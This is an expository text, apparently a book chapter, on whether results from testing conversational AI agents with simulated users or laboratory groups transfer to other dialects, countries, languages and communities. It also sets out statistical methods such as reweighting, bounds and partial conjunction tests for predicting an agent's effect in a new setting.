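Cho and colleagues argue that if a moderator bot makes people more cooperative while they are pretending to argue, it will also help in a real argument. They cite the Stanford Prison Experiment, in which students played guards and prisoners, and Milgram's obedience experiments as simulations that produced general findings. But Milgram's participants weren't role-playing, since they believed the shocks were real. In Geller's role-played version, obedience fell less than in Milgram's original when the experimenter left the room. Role players may therefore respond differently from other people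 when the situation changes, including when a moderator bot is added.

Training mediators doesn't require an accurate estimate of how real people respond to them. A trainer might instruct an actor to calm down as soon as the mediator acknowledges the actor's grievance. This is a sensible way to teach because it rewards the mediator for doing the right thing. But it can't show how often acknowledging a grievance calms a real person, because the trainer chose the actor's reaction in advance. A trainer can also make every session a crisis, but a researcher estimating an average effect needs to know how common crises are.

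Developers can also use simulated arguments to refine their bots. While writing instructions for their moderator bots, Cho and colleagues had a language model play a rude, extreme Reddit user who refused to change their mind. They read the resulting conversations, revised the instructions and tried again. The simulated user only had to be difficult enough to expose the bot's mistakes.

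## Dialects, countries and communities

The people who test an agent can differ from its users in who they are, how they speak and which rules their community follows. Suppose a company tests a discussion facilitator on American students and then installs it in an online forum for retired nurses in Manila. The nurses are older, they mix Filipino with English, and their moderators may delete any post that gives medical advice. Testing the agent on older Americans would address the difference in age, but the agent might still misread a message in Filipino or break the forum's rules.

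### One agent and five groups of users

Seshadri and colleagues measured how well one agent, GPT-4o, served people from different backgrounds. They chose 18 of τ-bench's 115 retail tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. They removed names and personality descriptions from the briefings so that participants had no instructions about what sort of person to be.

In the United States, they recruited speakers of Standard American English and of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) describes African American English as a rule-governed variety used mainly by Black Americans. In AAVE, for example, "be" can mark a habit, so "my parcels be late" means they are usually late. An agent that takes this as a complaint about one delivery might look up the wrong order.

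The researchers also recruited people aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each row of the table represents about 40 people, except the row for AAVE speakers aged 55 or older, which represents 22. Calibration errors are in percentage points, and a lower error means the simulated user better predicted how the agent did with that group.

| Participants | Age | Agent's success | Calibration error |
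|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, AAVE | 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| US, Standard American English | 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| US, AAVE | 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| US, Standard American English | 55+ | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, AAVE | 55+ | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India | 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Across all ages, the success rate was 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for AAVE speakers, a gap of 11.2 points. The calibration error was 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for AAVE speakers. Adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for speakers of Standard American English as for AAVE speakers.

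The simulated user's average success rate was 50% because the researchers picked equal numbers of tasks at each success level from 0% to 100%. A developer who compared this average only with results from speakers of Standard American English would have seen an almost perfect match and had no reason to doubt the simulator.

The choice of simulator affected the agent's success rate nearly as much as the choice of people did. On all 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the user and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. Sonnet 4.5 may have seen the benchmark during training. A developer who changed simulators between two tests could mistake a nine-point shift like this one for a difference between populations.

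### Dialect or something else

The agent took the right action with the wrong details, such as exchanging a lamp for the wrong model, in 39.0% of tasks with AAVE speakers, compared with 25.2% with speakers of Standard American English. Yet both groups averaged about 15 turns per conversation and 12 to 13 words per message, and used polite words in about a fifth of their turns. A simulator could match speakers on all these simple measures and still miss whatever made the agent fail.

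The cause may not be dialect. Seshadri and colleagues kept only White participants who said they mostly used Standard American English and Black participants who said they mostly used AAVE, so the study can't separate dialect from race. They also asked about everyday English, but some people write more formally to a shop than they talk at home.

The briefings may also have contributed. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with human participants and attributed 62% of the failures to the user alone. Someone who misread the briefing could ask for the wrong item, and the agent would fail the task by following the request. The briefings were in standard English, so they may have been easier for some participants to follow than for others.

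Experiments on text alone can isolate the effect of grammar. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) found that models answered exam-style questions less accurately when the questions used the grammar of non-standard dialects. There is no speaker whose race or income could explain the drop, so it must come from the wording. The paper also cites evidence that AAVE written by people lowers scores more than text converted into AAVE by a rule-based program. Telling the model to translate the question into Standard American English first does not close the gap.

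These results make dialect a plausible cause of at least part of the difference in Seshadri's study. They also suggest that a tester who converts a simulator's messages into AAVE using fixed rules will underestimate the problem. Asking the model to write in AAVE isn't a safe alternative, because its attempts often contain grammatical mistakes and reinforce stereotypes, according to research reviewed in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026).

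### What the country comparison can show

The differences between countries were not statistically significant, but the study could only have detected large ones. Forty people completing four tasks each produce 160 conversations. If the conversations are independent and the agent succeeds about 45% of the time, the standard error for one group is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{160}} \approx 3.9 \text{ points}$$

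The difference between two such groups has a standard error of about 5.6 points, so a real gap of ten points could easily go undetected. By the same calculation, the 8.2-point gap between the two American groups aged 18 to 34 is only about 1.5 standard errors. The overall dialect result is more convincing because it combines three age groups.

Small groups also inflate the calibration error, because random variation in either direction counts as error. With 160 conversations spread over six levels, even a perfect simulator would have a calibration error of roughly seven points. The three-point gap between India and Kenya is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

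The samples don't represent their countries either. All the participants were proficient in English, and those outside the United States were under 35. In Nigeria, where the recruitment website had few users, the researchers relied on participants to recruit people they knew. People who know each other tend to be alike, so the Nigerian group may be less varied than you'd expect for its size.

### Why naming a nationality isn't enough

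Some testers try to represent a population by adding a nationality to the simulated user's persona. But models learn from a great deal of text in which people describe other groups. The phrase "an Indian customer" is more common in writing about Indians than in messages from Indian customers, because someone returning a kettle in Mumbai rarely mentions being Indian.

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) asked GPT-4 to answer as a member of various groups, then compared its answers with those of actual members and those of outsiders imitating them. In many cases, GPT-4's answers were closer to the outsiders' answers.

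Models can stereotype the people they play in specific ways. *From Anger to Joy* (2025) gave four models personas from 110 nationalities and asked which emotions people would feel in various situations. The models' answers exaggerated cultural norms. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), models playing Black people often described themselves with words like "resilience", and models sometimes switched language when playing Hispanic people but not when playing any other group. The results also depended on how the instructions presented the persona, so two testers simulating the same group can get different users.

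Seshadri and colleagues tried country personas on their 18 tasks. They gave the simulator a typical first name and a city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai, and ran each task five times.

| | Success with people | Success with country persona | Calibration error, no persona | Calibration error, country persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 46.2% | 55.6% | 18.9 | 11.0 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 51.1% | 15.6 | 24.2 |
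| Nigeria | 43.7% | 47.8% | 17.6 | 18.1 |

The persona improved calibration for India, worsened it for Kenya and made almost no difference for Nigeria. Even for India, the average success rate with the persona was further from the human figure than the 50% the simulator averaged without one. The researchers saw no obvious cultural references or stereotyped language in the conversations, so a tester who read a few transcripts wouldn't have known which persona to trust. Some of these changes are probably noise, because the researchers sorted the tasks into new difficulty levels after each set of runs.

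Telling the simulator to be less polite, without naming any country, lowered the calibration error by four to six points for AAVE speakers, Indians and Kenyans, but raised it slightly for Nigerians and speakers of Standard American English. Copying this one observed behaviour was about as useful as naming a country.

More detailed personas have limits too. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) builds them from the World Values Survey and acknowledges that this captures only the part of culture that surveys can measure. Knowing that people in a country value tradition isn't enough to simulate how they would complain about a late parcel. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) compared model-written and human answers in Bangladesh for personas defined by religion, gender and politics. The human answers scored higher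 in every category on a scale that includes credibility and empathy.

Many researchers don't say whom their personas should represent. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 studies and found that 43% targeted an undifferentiated "general population". Only 35% discussed whether their personas were representative, and about half mentioned no demographic attribute in the main text. A third reused existing collections of personas without changes. Not all these studies were testing agents, and a persona for a film character doesn't need to represent a population. But it is hard to check a simulated user who loves going to Disney World, like one persona in the review, against real customers.

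### Testing in English and deploying in another language

Translating the conversation may be the easy part of adapting a test to another language. In *SEATauBench*, Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026) adapted a later version of τ-bench to Mandarin, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian and Filipino. They translated parts of the task separately to see which ones caused problems. The table averages the results over the five languages.

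| Parts in the local language | Agent's success |
|---|---|
| None | 62% |
| Conversation only | 61% |
| Descriptions of the agent's tools only | 55% |
| Conversation, tools, company policies and data | 51% |

A company that tested only a translated conversation would have seen almost no loss. This may be realistic if its policies and databases will stay in English, but a Thai shop probably keeps its records in Thai. With everything translated, success ranged from 45% in Thai to 58% in Mandarin. One model, Qwen3-235B, did best on retail tasks in English, at 59%, and worst on them in the other languages, at 25%. (The tools-only figure averages two models instead of three, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others.)

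Poor translation could explain some of the losses. Native speakers found four serious errors in about 1,000 pieces of translated text, which suggests that mistranslation wasn't the main cause. However, accurate translations can still sound unnatural. *J-tau* (2026), a benchmark built for Japanese, criticises the earlier reliance on machine translation for producing unnatural conversations.

A good result in text is weak evidence about voice. In *τ-Multilingual*, Ray, Paiva and colleagues (2026) ran 4,500 simulated phone calls with five voice systems. Success in Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese and Hindi was within 3.2 points of English, but it was 8.4 points lower in Mandarin and 14.7 points lower in Korean. The systems more often failed to respond in Korean and interrupted more in Mandarin. Mandarin had been the strongest of the five translated languages in Nguyen's typed test.

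In both benchmarks, a language model played the customer. If the simulator writes worse Thai than English, some of the apparent decline in the agent's performance comes from the simulator. Real Thai customers might also write less formally, or mix in English, in ways that neither the simulator nor the translated task includes.

### A trial session in rural India

Field studies outside North America and Europe are scarce, although the randomised trial of the medical agent PreA took place in China. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026) reports a smaller study in which 20 community health workers in rural India practised difficult conversations with a chatbot that played a villager. They generally liked it, and one said she had answered as she would when talking to women in her village.

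The researchers doubt that this enthusiasm would lead to regular use. Nineteen of the workers already knew of another chatbot, available through WhatsApp, that answers clinical questions. When asked when she had last used it, one of the nineteen talked about her workload and the digital reports she had to file. Novelty and a wish to please the visitors may also have increased the workers' enthusiasm.

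The session revealed uses that the designers hadn't planned. For example, two workers suggested playing the simulated villager's voice during a home visit to help persuade a reluctant family. Network problems also disrupted four of the 20 conversations. A test on a fast office connection, with participants who only followed the instructions, would have missed both the new uses and the disruptions.

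### Rules that differ from one forum to the next

Even people of the same age who speak the same language can belong to communities with different rules. In *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) studied 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 Reddit forums in 2016 and 2017. For each forum, they trained a program to predict which comments its moderators would remove. They then ran the removed comments through all 100 programs to estimate whether each forum's moderators would have removed comments posted elsewhere.

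The researchers found eight norms shared by nearly all the forums, 21 shared by groups of forums and 15 specific to single forums. The table gives examples.

| Type of comment | Where moderators would probably remove it |
|---|---|
| Personal attack | Nearly everywhere |
| Thanks and nothing else | r/askscience, r/AskReddit, and groups including r/LifeProTips and r/videos |
| Joke | A group including r/science and r/AskHistorians |
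| Personal anecdote | r/askscience, and groups including r/wow and r/nosleep |
| Acknowledging a good point | A group including r/churning and r/nosleep |
| Too much hedging | A group including r/politics and r/depression |

Suppose an AI facilitator thanks someone for sharing and asks whether others have had a similar experience. This would be natural in r/depression, a support forum, and the study found no norm against thanks or anecdotes in its group. In r/askscience, where people ask scientists questions, it would encourage members to post anecdotes that moderators then remove. A facilitator could get excellent ratings for warmth in a laboratory and still be a nuisance in r/askscience.

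These norms are estimates, and a norm that most forums in a group share may not apply to all of them. The researchers couldn't see the conversations around the removed comments, and they discarded 32 of the 100 topics they examined because they couldn't tell which rule the comments had broken. Moderators might also let an official facilitator post comments that they would remove if an ordinary member wrote them. Rules change too, so a developer should ask the current moderators instead of relying on a list from 2017.

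What members reward can differ from what moderators allow. *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (2024) examined highly upvoted comments in 80 forums and found that humour was one of very few qualities valued in at least three-quarters of the forums. A developer might reasonably conclude that a facilitator should joke occasionally, but this would be a mistake in r/AskHistorians.

General measures of bad behaviour have the same weakness. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) warns that applying site-wide standards can unfairly mark a minority community as badly behaved because its norms differ. A facilitator that relied on such a measure might keep correcting people for talking in ways that everyone present accepts.

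Some communities object to AI regardless of what it writes. *AI Rules?* (Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues, 2024) examined the rules of more than 300,000 Reddit forums. Rules about AI were still uncommon, but the number of forums with them almost doubled during the study period. In a forum that bans AI-generated comments, even a tactful and accurate message from an AI facilitator would break the rules.

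A simulated community may not reproduce the habits of the real one. Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) modelled a technology forum on Voat, a site similar to Reddit, in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*. Over 30 simulated months, the numbers of users and new posts were close to the real figures. But the simulated opening posts were much more toxic than real ones, and the replies were less toxic. A facilitator tested there would face too few hostile replies.

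### When populations respond alike

Many psychological effects hardly vary between countries, so one could object that this concern about populations is excessive. *Many Labs 2* repeated 28 published experiments with 15,305 people in 36 countries and territories. The results depended more on the effect being studied than on the location, and they differed little between Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies and others. Only 11 of the 28 effects varied significantly across samples, and most of that variation was slight.

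This is good evidence against assuming that every new country needs its own theory. But 16 of the 28 effects were smaller than 0.2 standard deviations, and an effect close to zero everywhere will look uniform. Most of the effects that did vary were among the largest.

The experiments also gave everyone much the same material, whereas a conversational agent writes a different reply to each person. If it misunderstands one group more often, that group gets worse replies. People in two countries who would respond equally well to good advice could still get different results, because the agent gave good advice in only one of the countries.

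Some conversational experiments do show similar effects in different countries. In *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees*, Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues (2026) tested the same set of chatbots on 554 people in the UK and 250 in Kenya. The most effective chatbot in both countries put participants inside a first-person story. It raised support for refugees by 9.7 percentage points in the UK and 12.6 in Kenya, compared with a chat about everyday life. An organisation that used the UK results to choose a chatbot for Kenya would therefore have chosen the most effective one tested.

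A chatbot that corrected false beliefs seemed to transfer less well. It raised support by 1.1 points in the UK (standard error 1.4), which wasn't significant, and by 6.9 points in Kenya (standard error 2.9), which was. The 5.8-point difference has a standard error of about 3.2, so it could be due to chance, and these results don't establish that factual correction works only in Kenya.

The difference, if it is real, may be due to age or contact with refugees rather than nationality. In the Kenyan sample, 88% of participants were under 35, compared with 39% in the British one, and the Kenyans reported far more contact with refugees. Each result might therefore be a poor guide to other groups in the same country, such as young Londoners who work with refugees or older people in Nairobi.

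Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, also report similar effects across countries. About 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore judged real photographs, some of which had false captions. A fact-checking chatbot slightly improved their judgement, but the advantage had disappeared a week later. The researchers found no significant difference between countries in how the effects changed over that week (p = 0.77), and concluded that the effect was the same in all three.

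The data don't support so strong a conclusion. For the main comparison over the week, the study had at most a 41% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size within a single country, and detecting a difference between countries is harder. The chatbot also reduced people's willingness to share false claims in India and Singapore, but not significantly in the United States. The American data were collected in the weeks before the 2024 presidential election and the rest in early 2025, so the election might explain even a clear difference between the countries.

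## Predicting the effect in a new setting from laboratory data

Suppose a company has tested a facilitation agent on groups of paid strangers and wants to use it in a federation of housing co-operatives. The laboratory data can help predict the agent's effect there only if the company can describe how the two settings differ and makes assumptions about which differences matter.

### Four dimensions

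*A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) draws on a taxonomy that Egami and Erin Hartman published in 2023. The taxonomy divides external validity into four dimensions: units, treatments, outcomes and contexts.

The units here are the groups and their members. Co-operative members may be older than the recruited participants, and their discussions may be heated more often.

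The treatment is the agent as people encounter it, including its underlying model, its instructions, how often it speaks and whether the chairperson can mute it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists rapidly changing AI systems among the threats to external validity.

The outcome may differ too. A laboratory can ask members whether they would meet again, but the federation cares whether they turn up. Using the same automatic scorer in both places doesn't guarantee comparable results. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) warns that a scorer's measured performance may not carry over to a different population, even if its version stays fixed. Suppose a scorer catches 90% of hostile discussions and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If 10% of discussions are hostile, half of its flags are false alarms, but the share of false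 alarms falls to about 7% if 60% of discussions are hostile.

Context covers the circumstances that all groups in a study share, such as the stakes, the audience and the year. *Knowledge Decays* (Munger, 2019) argues that old findings can become a large source of error when the thing under study changes quickly.

The same feature can be a property of the units in one study and of the context in another. If some laboratory groups are heated and others calm, researchers can estimate the agent's effect in each kind of group. If all the groups are calm, calmness is part of the context, and they can't estimate the effect in heated groups from the data.

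Differences in units between the laboratory and the new setting are easier to adjust for than differences in treatments or outcomes, which have no general statistical correction. The company does best to test the agent it will install and measure the outcome it cares about.

### Reweighting

An effect modifier is a feature of users or settings that changes how large an agent's effect is, or its direction. Suppose that heat is the only one. The average effect in the target setting is the sum of the effects in all its groups, divided by the number of groups. Sorting the groups by type first doesn't change the total, so:

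$$\tau^* = \sum_g p^*_g \, \tau^*_g$$

Here $p^*_g$ is the share of target groups that are of type $g$, and $\tau^*_g$ is the average effect among them. So far this is only arithmetic. The company can find out the shares, but it doesn't know the effects, because it hasn't run the agent there. It therefore assumes that each type of group responds as it did in the laboratory, where the effect was $\tau_g$:

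$$\tau^* = \sum_g p^*_g \, \tau_g$$

In the invented example below, the effect is the change in the percentage of members willing to meet again.

| Type of group (invented data) | Agent's effect | Share in laboratory | Share in target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | +6 points | 90% | 40% |
| Heated | −4 points | 10% | 60% |

$$\text{laboratory: } 0.9 \times 6 + 0.1 \times (-4) = +5 \qquad \text{target: } 0.4 \times 6 + 0.6 \times (-4) = 0$$

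The agent looks useful in the laboratory but has no average effect in the co-operatives, even though calm and heated groups each respond exactly as they did in the laboratory. The average benefit falls by one point for every ten-percentage-point drop in the share of calm groups, so the agent would do slight harm if 30% of groups were calm. If the company could switch the agent off in heated groups, the average gain across all the co-operatives would be 2.4 points.

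The prediction is less certain than the laboratory result. Suppose the laboratory had 200 groups, half of each type got the agent, and scores within each type had a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error would then be about 2.1 points for the laboratory result of +5 and about 4.1 for the predicted effect of 0. The prediction's standard error is larger because the estimate for heated groups gets 60% of the weight but comes from only 20 groups. With 100 groups of each type, it would have been about 2.2.

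### What the company has to assume

Reweighting works only if the company has identified and measured every effect modifier whose distribution differs between the settings. If people in calm co-operative groups also hold old grudges, and grudges change how people respond to a facilitator, then +6 is wrong for those groups. The company doesn't need to adjust for differences that don't modify the effect, such as members' age if the agent helps older and younger groups equally.

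The company also has to measure heat the same way in both places, and before the agent says anything. If it sorts groups by something the agent has already changed, the formula will be wrong.

Finally, every type of group in the target setting has to appear in the laboratory data. Statisticians call this *overlap*, and tests of AI facilitators often lack it because the groups tested have mostly been calm.

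### When a type of group is missing

Suppose the laboratory had recruited only calm groups and found an effect of +6. The company can give more weight to some calm groups than to others, but none of them becomes a heated group. Measuring more characteristics doesn't help either. Huang (2024), in *Overlap Violations in External Validity*, shows that the resulting error is the missing type's share of the target, multiplied by the difference in effect between the groups that were present and those that were missing:

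$$0.6 \times \{6 - (-4)\} = 6 \text{ points}$$

The company would predict +6 where the truth is 0.

Huang's real example is a trial of cash grants for young adults in northern Uganda. The grants increased vocational training by 337 hours. When Huang reweighted the participants to resemble the rest of northern Uganda, the estimate fell to 207 hours, and its standard error rose from 16 to 68. The estimated gain in earnings fell from 14,000 Ugandan shillings to 7,220. But everyone in the trial had applied for a grant and passed a screening, so no weighting could represent people without the initiative to apply.

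Huang therefore calculated how serious the gap would have to be to wipe out each effect. The training effect would disappear if the missing type made up 37% of the population and accounted for 37% of the variation in the effect. For earnings, 18% of each would be enough. (The reweighted earnings estimate was only about one standard error from zero to begin with.)

People who drop out of a trial can create the same problem if nobody like them remains in the data. Developers face a similar limit when they evaluate a language-model system from logs of past use. According to *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), estimates from logs alone fail when the logs cover the relevant cases poorly, even if the finding would otherwise transfer.

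The company can still work out a range for the target average. Calm groups contribute 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 points to it. The effect in heated groups must be between −100 and +100 points, because the outcome is a percentage. Further assumptions narrow the range.

| Assumption about heated groups (invented data) | Lowest average effect | Highest average effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | −57.6 | +62.4 |
| Half their members would meet again without the agent | −27.6 | +32.4 |
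| The agent helps them no more than calm groups, and costs them at most 10 points | −3.6 | +6.0 |

The company could check the second assumption by surveying co-operatives before it installs anything. The third is a judgement about people and agents, and someone with experience of angry meetings might dispute it. These ranges also leave out sampling error in the +6.

Huang points out that assumption-free bounds tend to be extremely wide, especially when many units are missing. They can be useful when few units are missing. If only 5% of the co-operative groups were heated, the average effect would have to lie between +0.7 and +10.7, so the agent would help on average even if it had the worst possible effect on every heated discussion.

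Reversing the calculation shows that, with 60% heated groups, the agent does harm on average only if it lowers those groups' results by more than 4 points. Experienced mediators may find it easier to judge whether a loss of that size is plausible than to make an exact prediction.

### Which differences matter

Any two settings differ in many ways, and adjusting for the wrong difference can make a prediction worse. In *External Validity*, Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim call a causal effect *transportable* if researchers can calculate it for a new setting without experimenting there, by combining the results of an experiment elsewhere with observations of the new setting. Their method starts with a diagram of causes.

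The diagram for the facilitator has "agent" on the left and "willing to meet again" on the right, with an arrow from the first to the second. "Heat" goes above them, with its own arrow to "willing to meet again". A box marked "setting" has an arrow to each part that might work differently in the laboratory and the new setting. Leaving out one of these arrows means claiming that the part works the same way in both.

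| "Setting" has an arrow to | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | More co-operative groups are heated | Reweight by heat |
| Use of the agent | Chairpersons switch it on less often | Ignore it |
| Something with no influence on the outcome | Members write longer messages | Ignore it |
| Willingness to meet again | Neighbours respond differently from strangers, for unmeasured reasons | The laboratory effect can't be transported |

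*Transporting results in an observational epidemiology setting* gives the general rule that reweighting works if the measured features block every open path from the setting to the outcome in the causal diagram, after the arrows into the treatment are removed. If there is no such path, the laboratory effect applies unchanged in the new setting.

Because the laboratory assigned the agent at random, differences in how often people use it don't matter when predicting the effect of using it. But the effect of offering it will be smaller if half the co-operatives leave it switched off.

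The third row of the table is easy to get wrong when the feature is a proxy for something else. In Pearl and Bareinboim's example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to predict the result in New York. Language skills differ between the two cities, but they matter only as a sign of age, which nobody has measured. The researchers can't tell from data on language skill whether New Yorkers are older or are the same age and learned earlier. If New Yorkers are older, the researchers need to adjust the Los Angeles result. If they are the same age, the result holds, and adjusting for language skill would introduce an error.

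A company might make this mistake by using swearing to detect heated groups. Suppose that in the laboratory 10% of groups swear, and these are exactly the heated ones. In a club of old friends, 60% of groups swear but only 10% are heated. The agent's true effect there is +5, the same as in the laboratory, but reweighting the laboratory results by the share of groups that swear would give a prediction of 0.

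### Why context is harder to adjust for than age

Participants differ in age and education, so a single study can compare older people with younger ones. But the researcher usually sets the same stakes and audience for everyone. If each of 1,000 participants can win £3, the study can't show how the effect changes with the stakes. Recruiting another 9,000 people on the same terms would make the estimate more precise, but there would still be only one level of stakes.

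Running the study in a second setting is of limited help in predicting the effect in a third, because settings tend to differ in several ways at once. Suppose the agent gains 6 points among strangers with nothing at stake and no audience, and loses 4 in a pilot where members had money at stake and others were watching. The ten-point difference could come from the money, the audience or both. If the next setting has money at stake but no audience, the effect could be anywhere from −4 to +6, assuming that the two influences add up and that neither raises the agent's score.

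Boyarsky and colleagues tested this problem on seven experiments with microcredit (small loans to poor households), each in a different country. They tried to predict the result in one country from the results in the other six. The loans differed in interest rate, size and promotion, and allowing for curved relationships and combinations of these features gave nine terms to estimate. But six countries provide only five independent comparisons, however many households take part in each.

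The researchers therefore calculated bounds on the effect under explicit assumptions. For Bosnia, they limited how much each term could matter and assumed that more expensive loans don't make access to credit more beneficial. The range still included both large gains and large losses in household revenue. They then assumed that no combination of features or curved relationship mattered more than any single feature. This narrowed the range to 37–127 revenue units, which included the Bosnian experiment's own estimate of 80.

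That apparent success was fragile. With sampling error included, the interval ran from −1,070 to 1,407, so the direction of the effect was uncertain again. Leaving out any one of the six countries also made the direction uncertain. In four of seven ways of dividing the data for the analysis, no solution satisfied all the assumptions. For Morocco, where the experiment's estimate was 81, the same assumptions gave a range of −1,653 to 4,763.

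Other evidence suggests that measured personal characteristics often explain little of the variation in effects between places. In *Is it who you are or where you are?*, Lu, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2021) reweighted data from welfare-to-work programmes tested at many sites so that participants had similar characteristics across sites, and treated the remaining differences in effect as contextual. Participants' characteristics accounted for less than 10% of the discrepancies between sites, according to Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler's (2024) account of the study in *Beyond Reweighting*. Some of the rest could come from unmeasured personal characteristics, such as motivation.

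Researchers testing a facilitator can avoid part of the problem by varying the context themselves. For example, they could tell a random half of the groups that other members will read the transcript, which would isolate the effect of an audience. But they can't randomly assign some parts of the context, such as a ten-year feud with a neighbour.

### Predicting only the direction

Sometimes it is enough to know whether an agent will help or harm, which requires weaker assumptions than predicting the size of the effect. If the agent helps every type of group in the target setting, its average effect is positive whatever the mix of groups, so the company doesn't need to know how many groups are heated. The effects can also differ in size from those in the laboratory. A gain of 6 points could shrink to 1, and the prediction that the agent helps would still be right.

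The company usually can't test the agent with every type of group it will meet. It can test the agent in deliberately different settings and assume that the effect in the new setting lies between the smallest and largest effects observed. Under that assumption, if all the observed effects are positive, the effect in the new setting must be positive too. The company can check whether the effect is significantly above zero in each tested setting. It doesn't need to correct for running several tests, because the agent has to pass all of them.

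Requiring every result to be significant is strict, particularly when some of the studies are small. A *partial conjunction test* asks instead how many of the settings show a benefit. Suppose four settings give one-sided p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.010 and 0.20. To test whether the agent helps in at least $r$ of the $K$ settings, one takes the $r$-th smallest p-value and multiplies it by $K - r + 1$. (If the answer is lower than the one for a weaker claim, one uses the higher figure.)

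| Claim (invented data) | Calculation | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Helps in at least one setting | 4 × 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Helps in at least two | 3 × 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Helps in at least three | 2 × 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Helps in all four | 1 × 0.20 | 0.20 |

The data support a benefit in at least three of the four settings. But if the p-value of 0.20 came from a group of quarrelling neighbours, the other three results give a housing co-operative little reason to expect a benefit.

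The choice of settings matters more than their number. A company could test its agent on four topics, each with calm groups, and find a clear benefit every time. It would still be wrong to expect a benefit in co-operatives where 70% of groups are heated. With the effects in the earlier example, the average effect there would be −1, outside the range the company had observed. The company should include at least one test setting where it expects the agent to do worse than in the target setting.

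### Can anyone check the assumptions?

Critics argue that the knowledge these methods require is rarely available. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (2019) describes an "extrapolator's circle", in which the methods require so much information about the target that one could work out the effect without the original experiment.

The objection seems too strong when applied to the shares in the reweighting formula, because a federation can count its heated meetings without running the agent, and the count alone wouldn't show what the agent does. The objection is much stronger against the assumption that heated co-operative groups respond like heated laboratory groups. The direct way to check that assumption is to try the agent in some co-operatives and compare the results with those from the laboratory, but a company that has done so has less need of the laboratory data.

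Effects are harder to predict in conversation because what users type next depends partly on what the agent has just written. A new agent can therefore change the mix of conversations as well as its success in each. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that claims about performance in open-ended conversation need substantive assumptions linking the test data to future use. It concludes that benchmark averages have no defensible interpretation when nobody can justify those assumptions.

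A company that skips the formulas and installs the agent because it gained 5 points in the laboratory is still assuming that the co-operatives have the same mix of groups and respond in the same way. Pearl and Bareinboim remark that researchers prefer "to declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", because an explicit assumption invites criticism. But the chance of criticism is also a reason to state the assumption, since a chairperson who reads that 40% of the federation's meetings are assumed to be calm can say whether this is true.

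Jin and colleagues offer a partial way to allow for unmeasured differences. They analysed 680 studies at 65 sites from two large projects that repeated psychology experiments, and used the result at each site to predict the result at another. Prediction intervals that adjusted for characteristics such as age, gender and education missed the actual result too often. They sometimes did worse than unadjusted intervals because they understated the remaining uncertainty.

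However, the measured differences were a useful guide to the size of the unmeasured ones. When both were expressed in standard deviations, the unexplained shift in the results was usually no larger than the shift in participants' characteristics. In most cases, intervals widened on this basis contained the actual result about 95% of the time, and they were much narrower than worst-case bounds.

A company could use the same rule to decide how much to widen its own prediction. But the sites in those projects were all trying to run the same experiment, and the differences between them were mostly small and accidental. Jin and colleagues caution that the rule may not hold if, for example, one study recruits students and the next recruits only middle-aged people. Going from paid strangers to neighbours in a dispute is probably a bigger change.

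## Testing transfer in the field

Past comparisons of laboratory and field results give a rough idea of how far to trust a prediction like the one for the housing co-operatives. The largest collections of these comparisons come from psychology and don't cover conversational agents, but a company with no field results of its own can use them as a starting point.

### How often laboratory effects hold up

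*Research in the Psychological Laboratory* (Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman, 1999) used earlier reviews to compare the average effect in laboratory studies with the average effect in field studies for 38 pairs, such as the effect of anonymity on aggression. The two sets of averages had a correlation of 0.73, out of a maximum of 1, and the researchers concluded that psychological laboratories mostly produce truths rather than trivialities.

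Some pairs of results still differed widely. Ingratiation, which includes flattery, improved people's evaluations by 0.38 standard deviations in university studies but slightly worsened them, by 0.07, in the field. Tests on students might therefore overstate how well people would rate a flattering chatbot in real use.

Mitchell (2012) repeated the exercise in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* with 217 pairs from 82 reviews. The correlations in the table exclude one outlier. Industrial–organisational psychology is the study of people at work.

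| Laboratory effects | Correlation with field effects | Changed sign in the field |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.71 | 14% |
| Industrial–organisational psychology | 0.89 | 3% |
| Social psychology | 0.53 | 26% |
| Large effects | 0.83 | 3% |
| Medium effects | 0.56 | 6% |
| Small effects | 0.47 | 23% |

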